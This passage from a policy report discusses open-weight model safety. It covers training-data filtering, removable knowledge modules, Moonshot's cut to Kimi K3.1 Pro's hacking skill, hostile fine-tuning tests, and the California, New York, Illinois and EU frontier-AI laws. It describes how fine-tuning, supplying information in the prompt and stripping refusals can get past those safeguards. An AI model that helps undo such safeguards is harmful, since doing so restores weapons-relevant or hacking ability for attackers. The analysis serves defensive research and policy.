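2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and judged which were really about the dangerous topics.

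The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search caught, about 8% of the pretraining text. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. In a similar experiment in 2025, Anthropic scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. It found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose.

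To test the models' knowledge of biology related to weapons, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions. The set was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version that didn't present the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

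Researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly eroded the protection from circuit breaking. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

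There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 10,000-step figure. The people who built the defence also ran the attack, and outside testers have lowered many such figures before. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so a determined group could run a much larger one. Casper and colleagues noted that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the difficulty of collecting the right text would hinder an attacker. The questions also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon requires.

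Still, filtering has an advantage over the other methods, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than uncover knowledge it already has. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, called filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

Filtering training data doesn't always work, however. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not. In Casper and colleagues' reading of the evidence, filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and is much less effective for narrow scientific topics, or for tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to answer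 harmful requests.

### When the information is in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary, but models with circuit breaking still did badly, because that method disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as what it remembers.

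| What the tester did | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on harmless text | Knowledge stayed out | Safeguard soon failed |
| Fine-tuned it on the dangerous subject | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
| Put the information in the prompt | Safeguard failed | Safeguard held |
| Fine-tuned it and put the information in the prompt | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

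Models with both safeguards resisted more of these attacks than models with only one. But no model withstood the combined attack in the last row, even with both safeguards. That attack uses a common setup, since many people already connect models to search engines and document collections.

O'Brien and colleagues replied that if a search engine can find the information, the attacker could read it without the model. This argument holds better for facts than for skills. Much of an expert's advantage comes from knowing what to search for, which of two conflicting papers to believe and what the papers leave out. If the same is true of models, one trained on filtered data would be a worse research assistant even if it could search the literature. Casper and colleagues thought this likely but knew of no direct test on large models. Such a test would be especially useful because the value of filtering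 against biological weapons depends heavily on the result.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the dangerous topics. They had another AI model rewrite the scientific papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because text that sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

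### Modules that can be removed

Filtering training data withholds the removed information from every user of the model, including vaccine researchers. A company that wanted to sell a fuller version to approved laboratories would have to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to get both versions from a single training run. Eight of the researchers worked at AE Studio, a software company, two worked at Anthropic and one was independent.

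Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each dangerous subject to every layer of the network, next to a much larger core:

layer output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + …

Each m is 1 if the module is in use and 0 if it is not. When the model trains on a paper about virology, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from the paper, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on ordinary text, the core always learns, and a random module is occasionally active too, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Much of the model's knowledge of virology should then be stored in the virology module, and deleting the module should remove that knowledge.

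Roland and colleagues scored the result by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on a subject equally well:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match this one ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means that no knowledge is missing, and 0 means that all of it is. In a first experiment on children's stories, certain story topics stood in for dangerous knowledge. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately trained, filtered models. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Both scores are high for knowledge that was supposed to be missing, presumably because a model can learn a lot about one kind of children's story from the others.

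A more realistic experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. When some of the dangerous text had no label, GRAM removed the subject far better than filtering, which could matter a lot in practice because no one can label the whole internet correctly. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew with size, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's. This is encouraging for larger models, although Kimi K3 is 560 times the size of the largest one tested.

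For an open release, the developer would have to delete the dangerous modules from the model file, because anyone could reactivate modules that were only switched off. A company could then publish the reduced model and keep the full one on its own servers for approved customers. A developer that publishes everything it makes would gain less, since filtering the training data would produce much the same model without the work of building separate modules.

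The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is weaker than the evidence for Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues described their test as a limited adversary and expected even filtered models to recover some of the knowledge under heavier retraining. Unlike a filtered model, GRAM's core was also trained on some of the dangerous text, so a larger attack might reveal a difference between the two methods.

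In Anthropic's July 2026 post, Amodei cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the leading models. The company pointed out that the experiments measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. This matters most for cybersecurity, where the module learned from research papers, because a model that is bad at predicting the next sentence of a security paper might still be good at breaking into a server.

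### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has tried something similar with hacking on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. During training, the company found that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security-related text in the general data from the middle stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming material.

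It then compared the two versions on an in-house test. Each task used a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported the scores of two other models on the same test.

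| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 percentage points over K3 if Moonshot had not removed the data that it blamed for the rise. Removing the data reduced the gain by 9.5 points, so about five-sixths of it remained.

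The result looks a little better when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can often try again. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match the other version's success rate after three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and some may now be beyond the model entirely, so this calculation understates the effect. It still suggests that a 9.5-point fall in the success rate could be a small obstacle.

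The most likely reason is that hacking and programming take overlapping skills. Finding an exploitable flaw requires tracing how code handles unexpected input and noticing where it goes wrong, and debugging takes the same skill. Moonshot wanted an excellent programming model, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Each ordinary programming exercise in its training probably taught it something an attacker could use. By contrast, a model can learn to write good software without learning any virology.

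The case is weaker evidence about filtering from the start of training, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. The new model therefore began with K3's existing security skills, which were enough to solve a third of the tasks. Filtering the first stage of training as well might produce a larger drop in security performance, but it might also make the model worse at programming. No one has published that experiment at this scale.

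Moonshot AI's stated aim was to avoid releasing an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing model, and it did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. It said the model was still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that access to the model would help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. On Moonshot's own test, the cut moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, to below it. By that measure, the release added little to what attackers could already download.

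On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, at attacking simulated company networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither got through the institute's most difficult network, and none of the networks had human defenders. Each successful attack cost about $42.

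These results fit Moonshot's claim about hosted models, since Mythos 5 was about four months old when K3.1 Pro came out, but they fit less well with the idea that the release added little to the open models already available. The institute also found that, although Moonshot had removed some of the model's skill, K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, so staff had no safeguard to get around.

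Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because developers almost never report how a model would have scored without a safeguard. But its figures cover only the model as shipped, not how quickly someone could recover the 9.5 points by fine-tuning it on security material.

### Holding part of the model back

If a developer can't take an ability out of the weights, it could withhold part of the model instead. Casper and colleagues reviewed three ways of doing this:

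- The developer publishes most of the layers and runs the rest on its own server. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange messages for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small.
- The developer ties the model to particular secure chips. That requires special hardware, which few users have.
- The developer publishes an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle tens of millions of parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion.

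Users can't run the whole model independently under any of these arrangements, so none is an open-weight release in the usual sense. The survey treats them as possible steps toward one that let the developer watch how people use the model and still decide against releasing the weights. An ordinary hosted service is a simpler way to do this.

Other methods help to identify a model after release. A developer can build a watermark into the weights, either as an unusual behaviour that only its model shows or as a faint pattern in the weights' values. Researchers have also developed statistical tests to check whether two models came from the same training run. Such a test might have quickly settled whether Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, if Cursor had let someone examine the weights. It would not help with a copy on a criminal's own machine, because nobody else could examine it.

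### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Most safety tests examine the model as the developer intends to ship it, which suits a hosted model because customers will use it with its safeguards in place. The decision to publish a model's weights should rest on tests done after hostile fine-tuning, because testing the model as shipped can make the more dangerous of two models look safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has learned a lot about pathogens but refuses to discuss them, and answers 5% of dangerous questions correctly. Model B never learned the subject, doesn't refuse, and gets 30% right by guessing. After a day of hostile fine-tuning, A answers 80% correctly and B answers 35%.

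Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how capable the model could become at malicious tasks. It had delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety work, during which its researchers fine-tuned the model for such tasks and tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with access to a web browser for biology and on security puzzles for hacking. They then compared the fine-tuned copies with other leading models, both open-weight and hosted.

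The copies of gpt-oss altered to be more dangerous performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it did not pose a substantially greater danger than existing models, and published the weights.

The design has several strengths. It assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals, which people did soon after release. It gave the model a browser, so gaps in the model's knowledge could not make it look safer than it was. It also measured marginal risk.

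Özcan and colleagues objected that the standard, "no worse than existing models", permits more danger each year, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern how OpenAI used the result, and an outside body could run the same test against a fixed limit. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without any comparable evaluation, so OpenAI's test was well ahead of common practice. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

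A fine-tuning test like this gives only a lower limit on the danger. The testers may choose poor training data or the wrong settings, and people may find better methods a year later. Fine-tuning is also only one way to change a model. People can merge two models, compress one or cut parts out of it, and few researchers have tested tamper-resistant models against the whole range of changes. A test can also overstate the danger. With an unlimited budget, testers could teach almost any model almost anything, and the result would measure their effort rather than the model. Testers therefore need to report how much text, computing power and expert time they used, and ideally what the same effort achieved on a model that was already public.

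### What could count as a reasonable safeguard

A law that requires reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have, leaves courts to decide which safeguards a sensible developer would have used. At the end of 2026, their answer should depend on the danger involved.

A developer that trains a large model from scratch and plans to publish it should filter material on biological weapons out of its training data. Deep Ignorance used under 1% of the computing power for filtering, and its models lost no measurable ability in other subjects. A developer could object that nobody outside the laboratories has shown this to work on a model hundreds of times larger, and could cite gpt-oss as a warning. The result does need testing, but that is a poor reason to skip a precaution that takes so little computing power. The law should give developers credit based on what a copy modified to be more dangerous still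 can't do, since a developer could otherwise run a weak filter and claim to have taken care.

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model cannot filter the data used to pretrain it. The company can avoid adding dangerous material of its own, and it can test its version before publishing it. Expecting more would in practice forbid it to build on unfiltered models.

No public method removes the ability to carry out cyberattacks from a model that is good at programming. Moonshot's cut was worth making, and a court might well call it reasonable, but it was not sufficient, because the released model still solved 81% of the tasks. Precautions outside the weights could have made more difference. Moonshot could have let outsiders test the model before publication, given software makers early access to look for flaws, or waited longer to release the weights. K3.1 Pro was a hosted model for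 twelve days before the weights came out, and AISI published its results almost five weeks after their release.

Refusal training takes so little work that leaving it out is hard to excuse, and it is fair to criticise Moonshot for K3.1 Pro's complete lack of refusals in AISI's tests. But refusal training deserves almost no credit as a defence against the gravest harms. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training deserve no more credit until independent testers find that a method withstands much more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

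Deciding how large an attack a safeguard should withstand is also difficult. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for versions that other people had spent up to $10 million fine-tuning. The attack in Deep Ignorance, among the largest in the published research, used two chips for less than a day. Nobody has tested a safeguard against anything close to the bill's limit, and it would be unreasonable to expect one to hold. A regulator could instead require developers to test against an attack budget that a small criminal group might have, and raise that budget as computing gets cheaper. If a model is still dangerous after such a test and the developer has no safeguard that works, the only precaution left is to withhold the weights.

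## The enacted laws: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

None of the laws enacted so far expressly orders a developer to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. New York's legislature passed such a rule in June 2025, but the governor persuaded it to accept a replacement much closer to California's SB 53. California, New York and Illinois now rely on safety protocols that developers write themselves. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

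### The main duties compared

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and finds that all of them call on developers to assess and reduce severe risks and to write and publish a protocol. The frameworks differ more in which models and harms they cover. The table compares the duties of the largest developers.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
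|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | As California | As California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they write | A protocol on ten topics | The same topics, "in detail" | As California | Under the Code, a protocol and a safety report on each model |
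| What they publish | The protocol, and a report with each new model | As California | As California, plus audit findings | A summary of training data, and safety summaries where needed |
| Tests | Developer chooses them and summarises the results | As California | As California | Evaluation is compulsory and must include adversarial testing |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
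| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency management agency; Attorney General; outside auditors | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
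| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; protocols and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Kind of rule | Safety protocol | Safety protocol | Safety protocol with an audit | Testing mandate and safety protocol |

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a protocol and comply with it. The protocol must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including which model abilities could cause a catastrophe, how the company reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it considers these matters before releasing a model. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

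SB 53 does not name a test, set a passing score or prescribe a safeguard. Its ten topics leave out what other people may do to a model after release. SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for modified versions. Under SB 53, a company can comply by writing and following a protocol that tests models only with their refusals intact.

Publishing weights counts as a release under SB 53, because the law applies when a developer makes a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". But the law requires a report only for a new or substantially modified model. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for twelve days before it published the weights. If SB 53 covered such a release, a lawyer could argue that one report on the first day of the hosted service was enough, even though publishing the weights was the irreversible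 step.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. The model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore covers a gang that lets a model attack a power grid unsupervised, but may not cover one that does the same damage by directing the model step by step.

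SB 53 does not include a shutdown requirement. The final text also omits a committee's milder proposal that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills from Illinois, Michigan or New York. The omission makes almost no difference for open-weight models, since even SB 1047's shutdown requirement did not cover private copies.

Legislators also narrowed the bill before it passed by limiting the protocol requirement to large developers and removing the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, taking into account input from the open-source community and others, and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

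### New York's lost release ban

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deploying included making a model foreseeably available for others to modify or copy, so the ban applied to open weights. Developers also had to install appropriate safeguards and test whether someone could misuse or modify the model in a way that increased the risk. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

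IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports the AI Alliance's objections that developers cannot foresee every harm and that the bill would curb open-source development. The bill counted harm done by another person only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or a better protocol. Developers therefore didn't have to foresee every harm, but the last condition would still have worried open developers, because a prosecutor could nearly always suggest keeping the weights private.

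Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. The cuts included the release ban and requirements for future models from foreign developers like DeepSeek, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The original bill's clause covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million, is also gone.

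Hochul's objection to the ban was reasonable, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. But the legislature could have defined the term instead of deleting the rule, for example by specifying how much help a model would have to give a novice after hostile fine-tuning for the risk to count as unreasonable.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on about 19 March, so its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models seems to have been formally in force for about eight days.

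The replacement text, from the New York State Senate (2026), is a little stricter than SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an office that can write further reporting and publication rules. That office could probably make developers disclose how they tested fine-tuned copies, but it cannot block a release. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so one copy running on a private machine in Manhattan might bring a large foreign developer under it, though collecting a fine from that developer would be harder.

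### Illinois's outside auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together the states have set a national standard in practice.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its definitions and all ten protocol topics from SB 53. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

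CSIS counts Illinois's audit requirement as compulsory third-party evaluation, an idea that legislators in California and New York tried and then dropped. The requirement is narrower than that label suggests, because auditors do not have to test the model. They check whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on protocols and reports, and they examine its internal controls. An auditor can therefore find that a developer skipped a hostile fine-tuning test promised in its protocol, but if the protocol never mentions fine-tuning, skipping the test does not breach it.

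Illinois also does not count giving a model to others primarily for research as deployment, an exception that could matter for open weights. California and New York exclude only development and evaluation. Meta's original release of LLaMA, whose weights leaked a week later, might have qualified for the Illinois exception.

### Stolen weights and published weights

All three state laws require the protocol to cover cybersecurity for "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" makes clear that deliberately publishing weights is not a security failure, which readers of SB 1047 had to infer. The developer must protect each set of weights as its protocol describes, but only until it releases them.

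The duty still applies to stronger versions that the developer does not release. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it published, and a theft of that version would cancel the benefit of publishing only the weaker one. A developer that removes a virology module before release would have the same reason to protect the full model.

The European Code of Practice takes a similar approach. Its security commitments last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. This is a form of marginal risk test, which is sensible for theft because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they could download for free.

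The incident-reporting rules are harder to apply to open weights. The state laws treat unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a reportable incident if it leads to death or injury. An MIT or Apache licence lets anyone modify the model, so a hostile fine-tune is probably not "unauthorised". A developer whose licence forbids misuse might therefore have to report more incidents than one whose licence allows any use. Both must report harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

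### The European exemption for open source

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, and those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a European representative.

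To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model's licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", according to the Act as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It may not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The MIT and Apache licences meet the licensing condition. Llama's licence almost certainly does not, because it restricts use, and K3's probably does not either, because of its terms for hosting businesses.

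The exemption is reasonable for paperwork, since people who can download a model and read about its architecture need fewer documents from its developer. But publishing a model does not make it safer, so the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers of these models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security. Removing a ban on weapons from their licences would not release them from these duties.

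Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model can become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, that threshold is about 6.7×10²⁵. SB 1047 would have transferred a developer's duties to the fine-tuner once fine-tuning reached 3×10²⁵ operations. The state laws seem to cover a fine-tuner only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations of its own.

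### What the Code requires of an open release

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the Code that month.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets a limit on acceptable risk in advance, tests the model, and may release it only if the risk is within that limit. It must also give the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. Signatories choose most of the methods, but the AI Office can question whether they are adequate.

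The chapter's rule most relevant to open weights requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering training data and initially withholding the weights. No state law mentions fine-tuning attacks.

A developer of a strong programming model would struggle to satisfy this rule with safeguards in the weights. It would have to show that the risk is acceptable even without safeguards, perhaps because similar models are already freely available or because defenders have had time to prepare. This is the right test for an open release, but the Code leaves the initial assessment to a company that wants to publish the model.

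The Code also suggests ways to watch for misuse after release, such as monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums. These methods give a less complete picture than a hosted provider's logs, but they don't require access to private copies.

### One release under four laws

Suppose company A, from the SB 1047 example, has yearly revenue of $2 billion. It trains a new model with 2×10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights under the Apache licence in March 2028, when all these duties will be in force.

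| Law | By release day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a protocol; publish a summary of the model's risk assessments | Report incidents within 15 days; review the protocol yearly |
| New York | Do the same in more detail; file a statement of its owners and contacts; pay a share of the new office's costs | Report incidents within 72 hours; renew the statement every two years |
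| Illinois | Do the same as in California; file a similar statement; pay a share of the agency's costs | Report incidents within 72 hours; renew the statement and hire an auditor every year |
| European Union | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce the risks; under the Code, send the AI Office a safety report | Look out for new risks; report serious incidents; answer the AI Office's requests |

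If the tests find nothing alarming, A can publish under all four laws. If they show that a fine-tuned copy could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the outcome in the three states depends largely on what A promised in its protocol. Publishing is a violation if the protocol rules out releasing such a model. If the protocol only commits A to considering the result, the state statutes allow the release as long as A summarises the result honestly, though few companies would want to publish that summary and ordinary negligence law would still apply.

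In Europe, A would have to reduce the danger before releasing the weights. If it had signed the Code and could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it would have to keep the weights private. New York's original ban would probably have led to the same result.

Now suppose A's tests were reassuring, but a stranger later spends $2,000 fine-tuning the model and uses it to do $1.2 billion of damage to a power grid. If the model acted without meaningful human oversight, A must report the incident to all three states after learning of it. The state laws do not make A pay for the damage. Under the EU Act, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is a reportable incident regardless of how closely a person directed the model. None of the four laws imposes a developer's duties on the stranger.

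The EU's maximum fine for A is also much larger than the states' fines. In the earlier illustration with invented figures, following a strict protocol cost $40 million, while writing one and ignoring it cost $2 million plus the expected fine. If all three states imposed their maximum fine for one first violation, ignoring the protocol would cost $5 million in total. The EU's maximum fine for A is $60 million, so that fine alone would make compliance cheaper only if A expected more than a 63% chance of paying it. Several violations could increase the state fines, and a scandal might cost A more than any of these fines.

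### Enforcement so far

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" between its AI Office and providers as its first tool of choice, and planned to continue them after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards and impose fines. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A withdrawal could remove an open-weight model from its official page and perhaps from European hosts. A recall would fail, as Meta's attempt to contain LLaMA did, because people would already have copies of the weights. The talks are therefore most useful before a developer publishes a model.

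California is due to publish yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029 at the latest. The summaries will be anonymised, so readers may not learn whether an incident involved an open-weight model.

Some companies wrote protocols before any law required them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 ruled out releasing any model that Meta rated "high" risk for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. SB 53 makes such promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer that includes this rule in its current protocol and releases a high-risk model anyway.

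### Whether the laws ask too little

Supporters of stricter rules complain mainly that the laws let developers promise very little. The American Prospect reported that Hochul's changes replaced a protocol with a "framework" describing a developer's general approach, and that California had weakened its law with input from OpenAI and other large technology companies. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, replied that the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws, as quoted in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

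Bores is right that the minimum standard is higher than it was. A company that publishes a safety policy and then ignores it now risks a fine. The laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois also protect staff who report violations. CSIS observed that modest laws that reflected existing company practice have passed, while the most demanding proposals have failed, so a stricter bill might have failed too.

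But the rules on changing a protocol are badly suited to open weights. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could drop a promised fine-tuning test on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. The developer would have to publish its report on the model by release day, but the report might not make clear what had been dropped. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would close this gap and add almost no burden.

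A company that trains a model above the compute threshold but has revenue of less than $500 million must still publish basic facts about the model and report incidents. In all three states, however, the main fines apply only to large developers. Start-ups are therefore exempt from those fines, including some that might publish a very capable model.

The compute threshold may also miss the strongest open models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight in use for each token of training text. K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, uses about 104 billion weights at each step, so it would need roughly 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is about twelve times the leaked figure for GPT-4. This estimate is rough because reinforcement learning adds to the total, but the model may well fall below the threshold in all three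 state laws. It probably exceeded the EU's threshold, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

Lowering the state threshold to the EU's level would cover more open models, along with some that pose little danger. The revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

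Since 2 December 2026, amendments to the EU's AI Act have prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The three state laws do not cover this harm, although Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open models add considerably to the risk of it. The ban is easiest to apply to a service or app built to make such images, and will be harder to apply to the developer of a general image model that others have fine-tuned to make them.

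## Government review and approval before release

The state laws let developers decide whether to publish a model, and so does the European Union unless the AI Office intervenes. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a new voluntary review of some models before release, and members of Congress proposed letting the government block a release. The administration's review excluded open-weight models, although dangers discovered after release do the most harm with these models.

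### Four degrees of control

A government can take part in a release in four ways, which differ mainly in what happens if the developer won't cooperate or if the government does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the developer refuses | If the government does nothing | For weights that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | It can release the model anyway | The release goes ahead | Helps only if the developer agrees to wait for the results |
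| Mandatory testing | It breaks the law | The release goes ahead after any tests the developer must run itself | Warns defenders, but a bad result does not prevent publication |
| Power to block | The government can order it to stop | The release goes ahead | Works only if officials learn of the danger before publication |
| Prior approval | It breaks the law | The release waits, unless silence counts as consent after a deadline | Prevents an unexamined release, but a slow office can hold back a harmless model |

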